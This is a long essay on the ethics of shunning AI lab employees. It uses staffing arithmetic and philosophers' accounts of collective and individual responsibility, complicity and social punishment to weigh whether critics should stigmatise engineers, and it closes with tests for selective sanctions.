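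The argument from honest disagreement therefore applies to only some employees. Shunning everyone at a company treats engineers who have thought hard the same as those who haven't, and a critic who has stopped talking to all of them can't tell which are which. This is a serious objection to Miller, who wants to punish people, but a weaker one to Habryka, who withholds trust and membership without claiming that each person is to blame.

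### Who leaves, and who takes their place

The claim that shunning backfires concerns its consequences more than blame. In the 2022 thread, the commenter who defended safety-conscious staff predicted that if effective altruists avoided the top labs, people who cared less about safety would take the jobs. agrippa agreed that having people inside the labs seemed useful, but struggled to imagine what a well-meaning researcher on the Manhattan Project could have done to lower the risk from nuclear weapons.

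Stigma might make matters worse by driving out careful people faster than careless ones. A snub hurts more when it comes from someone whose opinion we value. For example, agrippa became vegan partly to impress people they admired. But commenters told both agrippa and Miller that leading machine-learning researchers mostly belong to other social circles. If so, disapproval from people who worry about AI will mostly affect employees who share that worry.

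Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and 300 of them are safety-minded: they take the risks seriously and would object if the company did something reckless. If stigma drives out 20% of these 300 and 5% of the other 700, the lab loses 60 safety-minded employees and 35 others, or 95 in all.

If the company leaves the posts empty, it shrinks by 9.5% to 905 employees, of whom 240, or about 26.5%, are safety-minded. If it fills the posts and 10% of the new hires are safety-minded, it has roughly 250 safety-minded employees out of 1,000, or 25%. The other 750 or so are not safety-minded, which is 50 more than before the shunning began.

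The fall after refilling follows a simple rule:

new share = old share − fraction of staff replaced × (safety-minded share of leavers − safety-minded share of newcomers)

Here 60 of the 95 leavers, or 63%, were safety-minded. If 10% of their replacements are safety-minded, the company's safety-minded share falls from 30% to about 25% (30% − 9.5% × (63% − 10%)). For the share to stay at 30%, the company would need 63% of its newcomers to be safety-minded. That seems unlikely when safety-minded people have just learned from the campaign to avoid the company.

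A lower share of safety-minded employees does not always make a lab more dangerous, because a smaller lab may also do less harm. Suppose that each ordinary employee adds one unit of danger and each safety-minded employee removes *b* units. If the posts stay empty, the departure of the ordinary employees removes 35 units of danger, and the departure of the safety-minded ones adds 60*b*. The stigma therefore makes things safer overall if *b* is below 35/60, or about 0.58, which means that a safety-minded employee cancels out less than about three-fifths of the harm done by an ordinary colleague.

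That changes if the company refills the posts. Ordinary employees then replace about 50 safety-minded ones, and the danger rises unless the safety-minded employees were doing at least as much harm as their replacements. Some critics might say they were. Rogero's complaints about safety research point that way, and *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that research into a dangerous capability can inspire colleagues to build it. But a safety researcher can do some harm without doing as much as an engineer who spends all day making the model stronger.

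The effect also depends on whom the stigma reaches. Suppose critics shun only capabilities staff, who hold 600 of the 1,000 jobs, and none of those 600 is safety-minded. If 5% of them leave, the safety-minded share of the lab rises slightly, even after the company replaces them. But some safety-minded people do work on capabilities. Eevee thought such jobs were wrong, but still preferred that people worried about safety fill them for as long as they exist. If 100 of the 600 are safety-minded and leave at the original rate of 20%, the share falls again.

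| Whom the stigma drives out | Leavers | Safety-minded share, posts empty | Safety-minded share, posts refilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all safety-minded staff and 5% of the rest | 95 | 26.5% | 25% |
| 5% of 600 capabilities staff, none of them safety-minded | 30 | 30.9% | 30.3% |
| 20% of 100 safety-minded capabilities staff and 5% of the other 500 | 45 | 29.3% | 28.5% |

At these rates, shunning capabilities staff raises the safety-minded share only if fewer than about 58 of the 600 are safety-minded, or fewer than about 16 if the company refills the posts. Critics who want to raise that share would need to know roughly how many of the people they are shunning are safety-minded.

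AI labs pay well enough to attract plenty of applicants. A commenter on Critch's *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026) thought people would always queue to do the work for eight-figure sums. The commenter argued that persuading one researcher to quit therefore delays dangerous AI only to the extent that the researcher is more competent than the replacement. This was meant as a reason not to bother talking to researchers, but it applies equally to shaming them into leaving. On this view, neither achieves much unless so many people refuse the work that the company can't find good replacements.

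Recent resignations don't show whether 20% and 5% are realistic. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 with a warning about its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in the same period and wrote about how hard it was to let principles guide actions. Both objected to something about the companies or the state of the world, and the article mentions no pressure from friends. Their resignations suggest that people with scruples are more likely to leave even without shunning. The case of the OpenAI researcher in Miller's thread suggests the opposite, since someone who took a job because of the danger has a reason to stay while others condemn them.

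### Losing touch with those who stay

Employees who stay at a lab despite being shunned would hear less from critics. An engineer whose old friends stop calling will probably spend more time with colleagues, who have every reason to think the work is fine. The employees most at ease with the work are also the least likely to seek out someone who disagrees.

Byrnes describes how a single bad conversation can lead a researcher to dismiss later critics. A critic tells a capabilities researcher that they are hastening the apocalypse and should join the opposition, and the researcher tells the critic to get lost. The next critic may have a far better argument, but the researcher thinks they have already heard it and that it was stupid. Byrnes would rather treat researchers as future allies and start from what they already believe. If a researcher already believes that AI is likely to end in disaster,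 he says, it may be fine to tell them more directly that their work is making things worse.

Workers who expect hostility may also avoid discussing where they work. Xataka relays the story of Gary, a 23-year-old at the data company Palantir, whose date called him a devil when she learned where he worked. Gary kept the job, which paid $250,000 a year, and now tells women only that he works in artificial intelligence. His friends had advised him not to mention Palantir in case it spoiled the evening for all of them. People who don't know he works there won't ask him hard questions about it. But Xataka also reports that some Palantir employees have begun to wonder whether they are the villains, so the disapproval may be affecting even people who hide from it.

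The hostility can also change the critics. Another commenter on *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* worried that if people call a researcher a murderer, a friend who might have tried to change the researcher's mind will decide there is no point.

Critics also need employees for information. Vendrov published his memories partly because the labs are so powerful and the public knows so little about them, and he hoped former colleagues would add their own. Employees with confidentiality agreements and valuable shares take a risk when they talk to outsiders, and they are unlikely to take it for someone who despises them. Critch made a similar point about companies in 2023. He thought critics attacked OpenAI more than other labs largely because it had published more for them to attack, and that this would teach its competitors to say less. Events in 2026 only partly fit his worry.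 OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their break-ins when public suspicion was already high, while Google, which had attracted less suspicion, saw no need to announce its own.

Some employees may already be allies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt within their own companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Miller's months of disgrace would fall on these people too. A researcher trying to organise colleagues would do better with outside friends who can offer advice, publicity or another job.

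Contact by itself doesn't achieve anything, though. Levin's main complaint about Eevee's post was that politeness would keep employees from learning that others think their work is harmful and may be judging them for it. An employee whose friends never raise the subject is no better informed than one whose friends have left. So the argument from lost contact supports friends who raise the subject despite the awkwardness much more than those who avoid it to keep the peace.

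### What a small movement can afford

Shunning may also damage the standing of the people who do it and make conflict more likely. Critch argues in the 2026 post that people who believe the other side wants to destroy them stop looking for arrangements that would suit both. If enough people say in public that two groups are enemies, the groups become more likely to behave like enemies, and eventually to fight. He thinks this could increase the risk from AI. He asks people to consider how often, and in front of whom, they say such things, though he doesn't ask anyone to lie. His main example concerned company leaders and politicians, so applying his argument to ordinary engineers extends it beyond that example.

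The commenters objected strongly. One said a group can be wrong to treat nobody as an enemy when somebody already treats the group that way. Another thought anger gets people to act when mild disagreement would not. A third feared that people who weigh every sentence for its effect on group relations will say less than they know. Critch agreed that warning people about real enemies can help them, and said he was describing only one downside.

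These objections are more persuasive against a leader who would knowingly gamble with everyone's life than against most employees. An engineer at a lab does not want to die any more than a critic does. If they disagree mainly about whether AI will kill them, they could both support something like the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race demanded, but treating the engineer as an enemy makes that common ground harder to notice.

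A small movement has a further problem, which a commenter raised with Miller under Soares's post. People who can't judge a danger for themselves look to experts, as they did to doctors about smoking and to climatologists about global warming. The experts on AI are AI scientists, and many of the most prominent work for the companies or run them. Critics will find it awkward to quote these people's warnings while also calling them evil. Miller could answer that confessions from the accused are especially convincing. That works for statements they have already made, but being called evil gives them little encouragement to make more.

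The OpenAI researcher made a broader claim, that radicals often hurt their own causes even when history later judges them to have been right, and gave animal rights and climate campaigns as examples. That is one person's reading of history, and Miller reads the same history the other way. Byrnes had a narrower worry. He thought a movement devoted to harming its enemies would attract people with almost nothing in common with those it needs. He was writing about sabotaging capabilities research, which is far more aggressive than shunning, but a movement known mainly for ostracism might have a milder version of the same problem.

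Critch gives one example of hostility that he thinks has already backfired. He used to find Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thoughtful about AI even where they disagreed. Critch recalls that between roughly 2015 and 2020, numerous safety advocates were incredibly rude to LeCun, in public and in private. By 2023 he thought LeCun's public statements about the risk had become much worse, and he held many of LeCun's opponents partly responsible in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*. He regretted not having spoken up. The story is plausible, but it rests on Critch's memory and his judgment of LeCun's views. LeCun also worked for a company that was investing heavily in AI, and he may have become more confident in what he already thought.

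Some people are trying the opposite of shunning. Marketplace's *At this San Francisco picnic, people share their AI anxieties* (2026) describes an October gathering in a park that the organiser, Dony Christie, chose because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. He wondered why people from the two labs couldn't meet there and work out a deal. A couple of dozen people came, though the article quotes nobody from either lab. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI and wants advanced AI development to stop completely, sat with Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company and thinks better security would solve much of the problem. They disagreed about whether safety is an engineering problem, though Gunasekaran also favours international cooperation to slow the race. Another guest, Matthew Khoriaty, had just turned down a job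 at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 to take an AI safety fellowship at a third of the salary because, he said, the world is at risk.

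## The case that responsibility lies with institutions

Someone can think AI labs are reckless and still see no reason to snub an engineer who works at one. On this view, companies, governments and the competition between them make an industry dangerous, so people who want it to change should put pressure on them. Michaël Trazzi took roughly this view when he blamed the race between the labs. Most of the arguments for it come from philosophers, who were usually writing about government departments, clothing factories or weapons research. Several of them also thought that individuals share the blame, but people who borrow their arguments tend to leave this out.

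### Many hands

Thousands of small decisions go into a frontier model. One team collects text, another keeps the chips running, and a manager approves the release after reading summaries of everyone else's work. If the model later causes terrible harm, each of them can truthfully say they controlled only a small part of its development.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), writing about officials of the modern state. People usually respond to the problem by blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. A minister may have known nothing about the decision that did the damage, and blaming the whole department treats a clerk who objected the same as one who forged the figures.

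Thompson prefers to judge each official by what they caused and what they willed. An official who wants to be excused therefore has to show that their own contribution didn't matter, or that they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. By this standard, the OpenAI team that noticed agents on an improvised message board in May 2026 and the leaders who misread the security incident of 5 July are responsible for different things. An engineer who joined in August is not responsible for the break-in.

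The man who named the problem did not think it excused individuals. It makes responsible people hard to identify, but it doesn't mean there are none. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) also argues that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility disappears when several people act together.

Thompson's problem is still a good reason for outsiders to be careful, since they rarely know who did what inside a company. But it has less force against Geoffrey Miller's main charge, that lab employees knowingly join a project that risks everyone's lives. Outsiders can find out what a company is trying to build without seeing its internal records.

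### Holding the company responsible

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a company can itself deserve blame. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he says that to be held responsible, an agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the reasons on each side, and have enough control to act on that judgement. Pettit thinks a well-organised company can meet all three conditions, because it has procedures for reaching a judgement and staff to act on it.

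Pettit argues that blaming a company is more than shorthand for blaming the people in it, because a company can reach a decision that none of its decision-makers supports. His example is a group of workers voting on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. The same could happen at an AI lab. Suppose the lab releases a model only if its hacking ability is low, its safeguards work and its monitoring is adequate, and three managers settle each point by majority vote. If each manager thinks a different condition is unmet, every condition still passes by two votes to one, and the lab releases a model that all three believe should be held back.

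| | Hacking ability low? | Safeguards work? | Monitoring adequate? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the company's rule |

All three managers think the company should hold the model back, but the company releases it under its own rule. If the model does harm, each manager can say that they saw a reason against release and voted accordingly. Braham and van Hees report that Pettit calls this a problem of "no hands", in which the group is responsible for the outcome but none of its members is.

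Pettit was also thinking of disasters such as the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off the Belgian coast, which killed nearly 200 people. The company's procedures were sloppy at every level, but a manslaughter prosecution failed because the court could not attribute the fault to a sufficiently senior person. If we refuse to blame companies in such cases, people can arrange to do harm together without anyone being held responsible.

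Pettit wants to hold the company responsible in addition to its employees. People who carry out a company's decision are still responsible for doing so unless they have an ordinary excuse. In the example, any of the managers could have noticed that nobody wanted the release and asked for a vote on it.

Critics of the idea point out that a company cannot suffer, so its punishment always falls on somebody else. A fine takes money from shareholders, including those who knew nothing about the decision, and a receptionist may lose her job because of it. This is a fair worry about fines, though it applies to most things governments do to companies. Pettit's argument gives us a reason to sue or regulate OpenAI, but it leaves open whether we should also shun or think less of a particular person who works there.

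### Liability and shared responsibility

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, asks what shoppers owe to the people who sew their clothes in sweatshops. She describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothing through an importer, which used an exporter in the Philippines, which hired a contractor, which spread the work among small factories and people sewing at home. The factory managers often treat their workers terribly, but they can plausibly say they have little choice about wages, because the exporter pressures them, the big brands pressure the exporter, and competitors undercut anyone who pays more.

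Young calls the usual way of assigning blame the liability model. It singles out the person who caused a harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge, and applies mostly to events that are over, such as a robbery or an oil spill. Young thinks this leaves out harms that arise when thousands of people follow normal rules and pursue ordinary aims. For those she proposes a social connection model, under which everybody who contributes to the process shares a responsibility to change it, even if they did nothing blameworthy and nobody can trace a particular injury to a particular purchase. She expects punishing one factory to achieve little compared with changing the process, because two more would open somewhere else.

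Her model fits the claim that the race between the labs is the real problem. It also covers far more people than the engineers, because someone who pays for a chatbot, or whose pension fund owns shares in Google, contributes to the race. A critic who shuns an engineer but subscribes to the product has some responsibility under this model and may be neglecting it.

But Young says she does not want to replace the liability model. Thugs who beat garment workers are personally guilty of crimes, and so are the managers who hire them. To apply her view to AI, we have to decide whether an engineer is more like the shopper or the manager. If the critics are right about the danger, I think the engineer is more like the manager, because the engineer carries out the process and the shopper only buys what it produces.

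 The comparison is imperfect, because many of Young's managers break labour laws and most AI engineers break no law at all.

Some readers think Young was still too lenient. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model leads us to play down real culpability, such as that of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so continued the Iraq war. Martha Nussbaum similarly argued in her foreword to Young's last book that someone who has a duty to help change an unjust structure and does nothing for years has failed in that duty, and that it is hard to see why it would be wrong to blame them.

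### Working within the law

A division of labour between law and individuals also supports the institutional view. Legislators decide how much risk a society will accept, companies compete within that limit, and people take lawful jobs without having to work out how their work affects the whole world. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown traces the habit of treating the state as the main agent of justice to John Rawls, who called justice "the first virtue of social institutions".

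One reason to leave such decisions to institutions is that a software engineer is badly placed to weigh future cures against a possible catastrophe. So are the engineer's friends, and nobody elected them to decide. Another reason is that rules protect scrupulous people from losing to unscrupulous ones. Young notes that this is the standard argument for state-enforced labour standards, which let decent employers pay fair wages without fear that rivals will undercut them.

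The economist Thomas Schelling took an example from ice hockey. In 1969, after a player suffered a serious head injury, another told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. Many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. A league rule requiring helmets could have protected them all without giving anyone an edge. Lab leaders who say that AI development should slow down, while their own companies carry on, describe their situation similarly. However, if the critics are right, wishing for a rule excuses lab employees less than it excuses hockey players, because lab employees endanger everyone else, while a player without a helmet mainly endangers himself.

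The division of labour also works only if somebody sets adequate limits. *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, a defence of the weapons industry, concludes that laws and professional codes are not always enough to guide the people who work in it, and that some situations call for more general moral reflection. If arms makers sometimes have to think beyond the rules, AI engineers almost certainly do too. McKeown also rejects the idea that we can leave justice to the state, and argues that individuals have a responsibility to take part in civil society.

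Companies sometimes try to help write the rules, as Anthropic did with the draft federal law that Wiblin attacked. If a company lobbies for weak limits, its staff cannot easily defend their work by saying that it stays within those limits.

### If one person refuses, someone else will do it

An engineer may admit that the work is dangerous but say that turning it down would achieve nothing, because the company would hire the next applicant. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a paper he first published in English in 1975, considers a scientist who says this about chemical weapons research, while agreeing that it would be better if the country did none. Glover worries that the same argument would excuse a hired killer or a torturer for apartheid South Africa's police, since someone else will always be willing to do those jobs.

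A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doesn't think this helps, because a full description of what everyone would be doing has to include that somebody else would otherwise take the job, and the answer is then the same as before. He instead considers the other effects of refusing.

A scientist who refuses weapons work can do useful research elsewhere, which the rival for the job might never have done. Refusing on principle also makes the work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. One scientist's refusal can encourage others to refuse, just as each person who sells during a run on a currency makes others more anxious to sell. Glover calls this a spiral. He is doubtful about people who take such a job intending to work slowly, because they would have to deceive their colleagues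 constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of their lives.

Most of this counts against taking a lab job, at least for someone who thinks the work is harmful. But Glover admits that such effects are not always decisive, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no prospect of other work might be right to accept.

Two years before Glover's paper, Bernard Williams imagined a similar person in his part of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism*. George is a newly qualified chemist in poor health, with small children and a wife whose job puts the family under strain. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in chemical and biological warfare research. When George says he opposes such warfare, the colleague replies that the job will still exist if he refuses it, and that the other candidate would pursue the research with far more enthusiasm.

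A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, would apparently have to tell George to take the job, but Williams doubted that this was right. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates his two complaints, that utilitarians make people responsible for what others do and that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. George has built his life partly around opposing these weapons, and Williams thought George could not simply drop that commitment because somebody else's plans had changed which choice would have the best results.

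Glover suspected that this gives people too much credit for keeping their own hands clean. He recalled a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. A person who refuses a job to protect their integrity, knowing that others will suffer as a result, may be acting like her.

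Glover also separates judging an act from judging the person who does it. We can admire someone's honesty or their horror of killing and still think it led them to the wrong choice. Likewise, a critic can believe that an engineer was wrong to join a lab and still think them a decent person, and then the mistake alone is a poor reason to end a friendship.

### How much harm one employee does

Rough arithmetic shows why replaceability matters so much. If a lab with 5,000 employees adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, that is 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 per employee if divided equally.

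*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) explains why it is a mistake to credit each contributor with an equal share of the total. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. Four people are already going, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If the fifth person joins, the ten die and no more miners are saved, even though an equal share of the rescue would credit the fifth person with twenty lives.

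In a second case, only four people can reach the platform, and the miners die if any of them stays away. One of the four could save fifty people elsewhere. An equal share of the miners is only twenty-five, yet leaving would cost a hundred lives. Parfit concludes that we should compare what happens if a person acts with what happens if they don't. For an AI employee, that gives:

expected deaths due to one employee = 8 billion × (chance of extinction if they take the job − chance if they do not)

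An equal share of 16,000 deaths corresponds to a difference of two in a million. The real difference is presumably close to zero for a cleaner and could be much larger for a researcher with an important new idea. Suppose an engineer would add two in a million if the job would otherwise stay unfilled. If the company would otherwise hire someone 95% as productive, the difference falls to a twentieth of that, or 800 expected deaths. If the other candidate is equally good, it falls to zero. It can become negative if the other candidate is better at making models powerful or, as in the earlier staffing example, cares less about safety.

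Glover does divide harm into shares in one kind of case. A hundred bandits each steal a single bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice losing one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. This works because nobody else was waiting to take a bean that a bandit left behind. The case is different for a popular employer, which has many other applicants for a job that someone turns down.

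Small contributions can still be harmful. Parfit says it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer should certainly worry about the same chance of killing a million. An AI lab engineer who really does add 800 expected deaths cannot dismiss them by pointing to the lab's thousands of other employees.

Many lab employees would also reject the calculation because they believe that their company, or their own work, makes extinction less likely. If they are right, the result should be lives saved instead of deaths, and a safety researcher who lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives. The calculation also leaves out any lives that AI might save through better medicine. Nobody has measured these effects, so a critic who accuses each employee of 16,000 deaths is assuming an answer to the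 question in dispute.

### Taking part in a wrong

Judging people only by the difference each one makes can produce absurd results. Parfit imagines two people who shoot the same man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, so by this test, neither did wrong. Parfit avoids this conclusion by saying that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm.

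Parfit's account of collective harm may not answer engineers who excuse themselves by pointing to one another. For Parfit, the people who together do a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If a lab could replace every engineer who resigned, their resignations would prevent nothing, whereas the chief executive might prevent the harm alone by closing the project. Taken by itself, the rule would then make only the chief executive responsible. By the same reasoning, a client who orders a murder would be responsible but the hired killer would not, provided that other killers were available. Researchers would be responsible under this rule only if they were scarce enough for a mass resignation to stop the work.

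In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for a harm even if their own contribution made no difference to it. The Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 would have burned the city even if any single bomber crew had stayed at home. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the deaths, because each intended to do his part in the joint attack. By the same reasoning, an engineer who knowingly helps build a dangerous system is accountable even if somebody else would have done the job equally well.

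Kutz's argument is probably the best reply to the replaceability excuse, but it needs care when applied to AI. The airmen set out to destroy a city, while the engineers hope to build something useful and safe. The engineers are now helping to create a risk, and whether that is wrong depends on how large the risk is and what might justify it. An employee who sincerely thinks the lab lowers the risk disputes that there is a wrong to take part in. Employees also share in the company's project to different degrees, depending on their roles.

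Complicity also does not require any particular penalty. Kutz thinks the proper response to a wrong depends on who is responding, so a victim may demand things that a bystander may not. Someone could accept his whole account and still conclude that a lab engineer's friends should argue with the engineer but keep inviting them to dinner.

### Boycotts and regulation

People who mainly blame companies will want penalties that fall on companies. The anti-sweatshop campaigners in Young's paper handed out leaflets outside Gap, Nike and Disney shops, but they also pressed institutions that buy clothes in bulk. In April 2003, Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to buy city staff clothing only from manufacturers that met several labour conditions. A city or university could similarly refuse to buy AI services from a company that rejected outside safety checks, which would not depend on millions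 of people changing their habits.

Miller had dismissed a consumer boycott because hardly anyone would give up Gmail or Windows. The commenter who proposed it had already pointed out that far more people use these products than know an AI developer, and replied that people would find it much easier to build and adopt alternatives if most of the world came to believe AI would kill them. That may be true, but such a belief would make almost any measure against the labs easier, including the stigma Miller favoured. Miller allowed that boycotts might be a useful addition to stigma.

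Customers who boycott one lab may move to another that is no safer, just as orders move from a closed sweatshop to a new one. Lost revenue can also hurt employees who had nothing to do with the decision that prompted the boycott. Regulation that covers every company avoids the first problem, but governments have to be willing to pass it and able to enforce it.

Measures aimed at institutions are compatible with shunning employees. Someone could cancel a subscription, campaign for a treaty and stop seeing a friend who works at an AI lab. To argue that employees are the wrong target, defenders of the institutional view need to show either that employees have a good excuse or that private people should not punish them.

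### When the law is weak and staff can leave

The excuses that work for George and for Young's factory managers are much weaker for most AI researchers. George has a family to support and few other offers, and many small factories are close to bankruptcy. AI researchers can earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and could usually find good work elsewhere. Some, such as foreign engineers whose visas depend on their jobs, have less freedom than their salaries suggest, but a researcher with several offers cannot plausibly claim to have had no choice.

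The appeal to law is also weaker. President Trump has rejected limits on AI development, and Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with non-binding goals. Obeying the law does little to show that a job is acceptable when the law hardly addresses the danger, so employees have to do more of the moral thinking themselves.

Researchers who blame the race between labs also have unusual influence over it because of their skills. Young reports the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that people who are better placed to help the vulnerable have a greater obligation to do so. A researcher whom several labs want to hire can publicly support a conditional pause, or refuse to work on a particular project, at less risk than most workers would face. If such a person says that the race is the problem but has never done anything to slow it, a friend may reasonably ask why.

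Going from that question to a punishment is harder to justify. Young thought that blame requires clear rules of evidence about what a person caused and intended. Courts have such rules and let the accused reply, but a circle of friends usually has neither safeguard, and weak regulation of AI companies doesn't supply them.

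## The case for limited and selective sanctions

People who take the middle position in this debate think that some lab employees deserve some penalty, but that anyone who imposes one should first find out what the employee did and consider how much the penalty will hurt. These are among the restraints that make a trial fair, and friends can adopt them without holding one.

### Avoiding people and punishing them

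In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should have considerable freedom to act on a low opinion of someone. He wrote that we need not seek such a person's company and "have a right to avoid it (though not to parade the avoidance)". We may also warn others about the person, and prefer other people when doing optional favours. On this view, a critic may quietly stop inviting an engineer to dinner but has no right to announce the decision on social media.

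But Mill was writing here about people who harm only themselves, the sort of person we think a fool "though doing no wrong to any one" (*Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*). Mill thought that public opinion could justly punish people who hurt others without breaking the law, and that an act stops being a private matter once it creates a definite risk of damage to the public.

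We cannot apply Mill's rule to lab employees until we decide whether their work wrongs anyone. If Geoffrey Miller is right about the danger, Mill would let critics condemn them openly, but if the optimists are right, critics may avoid them but should not make a show of it. Someone who is unsure has a reason to stick to quiet avoidance, which Mill allows either way. Mill's word "definite" is also hard to apply here. His example was a policeman drunk on duty, and the risks of that are familiar. Nobody has seen what a superintelligent machine does, and informed people disagree enormously about how likely it is to cause harm.

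Mill did not trust society to punish wisely, and the philosopher Linda Radzik quotes his warning about "social tyranny" near the start of *The Ethics of Social Punishment* (2020). Mill feared it more than many kinds of political oppression because it leaves people fewer ways to escape.

Radzik counts angry rebukes, boycotts, social withdrawal and public shaming as real punishments, but not simple criticism. She thinks wrongdoers deserve only to lose some of their protection against pressure, and that the pressure should push them to make amends. People usually defend punishment differently, by saying that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or that their suffering will deter others. Radzik also thinks that whoever applies the pressure needs the authority to do so.

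On this view, Miller's months of despair are a mistake, because an engineer's suffering has no value in itself. Critics also could not justify shunning one engineer on the grounds that it might deter students. The pressure should stop once the engineer has made amends.

It is hard to say what would count as amends for a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. An engineer cannot make a released model less capable, but could leave, campaign for a pause or tell the public what the company is doing. Making amends also requires the engineer to agree that the work was wrong, and one who sincerely thinks it was good could only pretend to be sorry. Radzik's account therefore fits people who privately share the critics' fears, like the developer whom Søren Elverlin met at a party, much better than honest optimists.

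### Public shaming

The philosophers Paul Billingham and Tom Parr think public shaming can help maintain good social norms but is very often wrong in practice. In *Enforcing Social Norms* (2020), they argue that shaming must be proportionate and necessary, respect the target's privacy, avoid abuse, and let the person rejoin the community afterwards.

The July 2026 march on the AI labs met some of these conditions but not others. The marchers asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei for a public promise about their companies. This demand concerned a public matter, and either man could meet it. But the marchers also chanted expletives at them, which was abusive and didn't make the demand clearer. Shaming junior staff would usually fail the test of necessity, because most critics have never tried talking to them.

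Guy Aitchison and Saladin Meckled-Garcia reject shaming on social media altogether. In *Against Online Public Shaming* (2021), they describe it as a collective attempt to ruin someone's reputation because of their supposed character, and to shut them out of public discussion and ordinary relationships. They think this fails to treat the target with basic respect and lets a crowd that nobody controls impose serious penalties without anything like due process.

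This leaves plenty of room for criticism. A critic can attack an engineer's research by writing online that it makes models more dangerous and explaining why. Writing that the engineer is evil, however, is almost exactly what Aitchison and Meckled-Garcia describe.

The LessWrong commenter who would call researchers' work evil, but not the researchers themselves, made the same distinction in 2025. He supported it with a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of hooligans who torment him. His wife, Berurya, points out that the psalm he relies on asks for sins to cease, not sinners.

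The line between criticising people's work and condemning their character is hard to hold. The same commenter's list of acceptable sentences includes one telling a researcher who ignores expert warnings that they are being "a disgusting creep". Researchers who hear that their work is evil may not notice that the speaker hasn't judged their character. The distinction is still useful, because a researcher can dispute a claim about their work, or change jobs so that it no longer applies, but can do little about a judgement of their character.

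### Six tests

These arguments suggest six things to check before punishing someone:

1. The person has done something wrong themselves, and does not merely work where others did.
2. The penalty is in proportion to their part in it.
3. The critic has the standing to blame them.
4. The critic has taken care to avoid mistakes, and has at least heard the person's side.
5. Other people are not already doing the same thing to the same target.
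6. The person can do something specific to end the penalty.

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen described how critics can lose the standing to blame someone if they have done the same thing or helped that person do it. Both are common among critics of AI labs. Some used to build models, and others spent years encouraging their friends to take lab jobs. Their criticism may still be true, and a former engineer may understand the work better than anyone. But they should admit their own part first, and they can hardly demand months of disgrace for others if they have not gone through any themselves.

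How sure a critic needs to be depends on the penalty. Suppose we compare the harm of punishing an innocent person with the good of punishing a guilty one. Punishment then does more good than harm, on average, only if:

probability of guilt > harm of a wrongful penalty ÷ (harm of a wrongful penalty + good of a deserved one)

If wrongly shunning someone does as much harm as rightly shunning someone does good, the critic needs to be more than 50% sure. If it does ten times as much harm, the critic needs to be about 91% sure (10/11). Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the required confidence rises with the relative harm of a mistake, so the same suspicion might justify withholding a recommendation but not ending a friendship.

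The fifth test is the easiest to overlook, because each critic sees only their own message. One reproach that takes 15 seconds to read is mild, but if 2,000 people each send one, the engineer has more than eight hours of them to read. Anyone who rejects an engineer's excuse that one more worker makes no difference at the lab should also reject a critic's excuse that one more message makes no difference.

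### Five employees

Even if the critics are right that the company is imposing an unacceptable risk, the tests give quite different results from one employee to another.

A lab's chief executive is the clearest candidate for sanctions. He chose the strategy, has the power to change it and knows more about the risk than most people. His statements are on record, so critics are unlikely to be wrong about his role. They may fairly condemn him by name for his decisions, refuse to honour him and turn down his invitations. He might reply that competition with other labs forces him to continue and that his replacement would be worse. That could explain why he doesn't stop alone, but not a refusal to promise to stop if everyone else does. Making that promise would also give him a clear way to regain his standing.

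A senior capabilities researcher has less power but may be very hard to replace, and probably has other offers. A critic needs to talk to the researcher first, because outsiders don't know what the researcher has argued for inside the company. If the researcher expects a catastrophe and can't justify continuing the work, a friend could reasonably withdraw from the friendship, and a colleague could decline to write a reference. Publicly naming the researcher is harder to defend, because it adds little to the pressure friends could apply, and a mistake would be difficult to correct.

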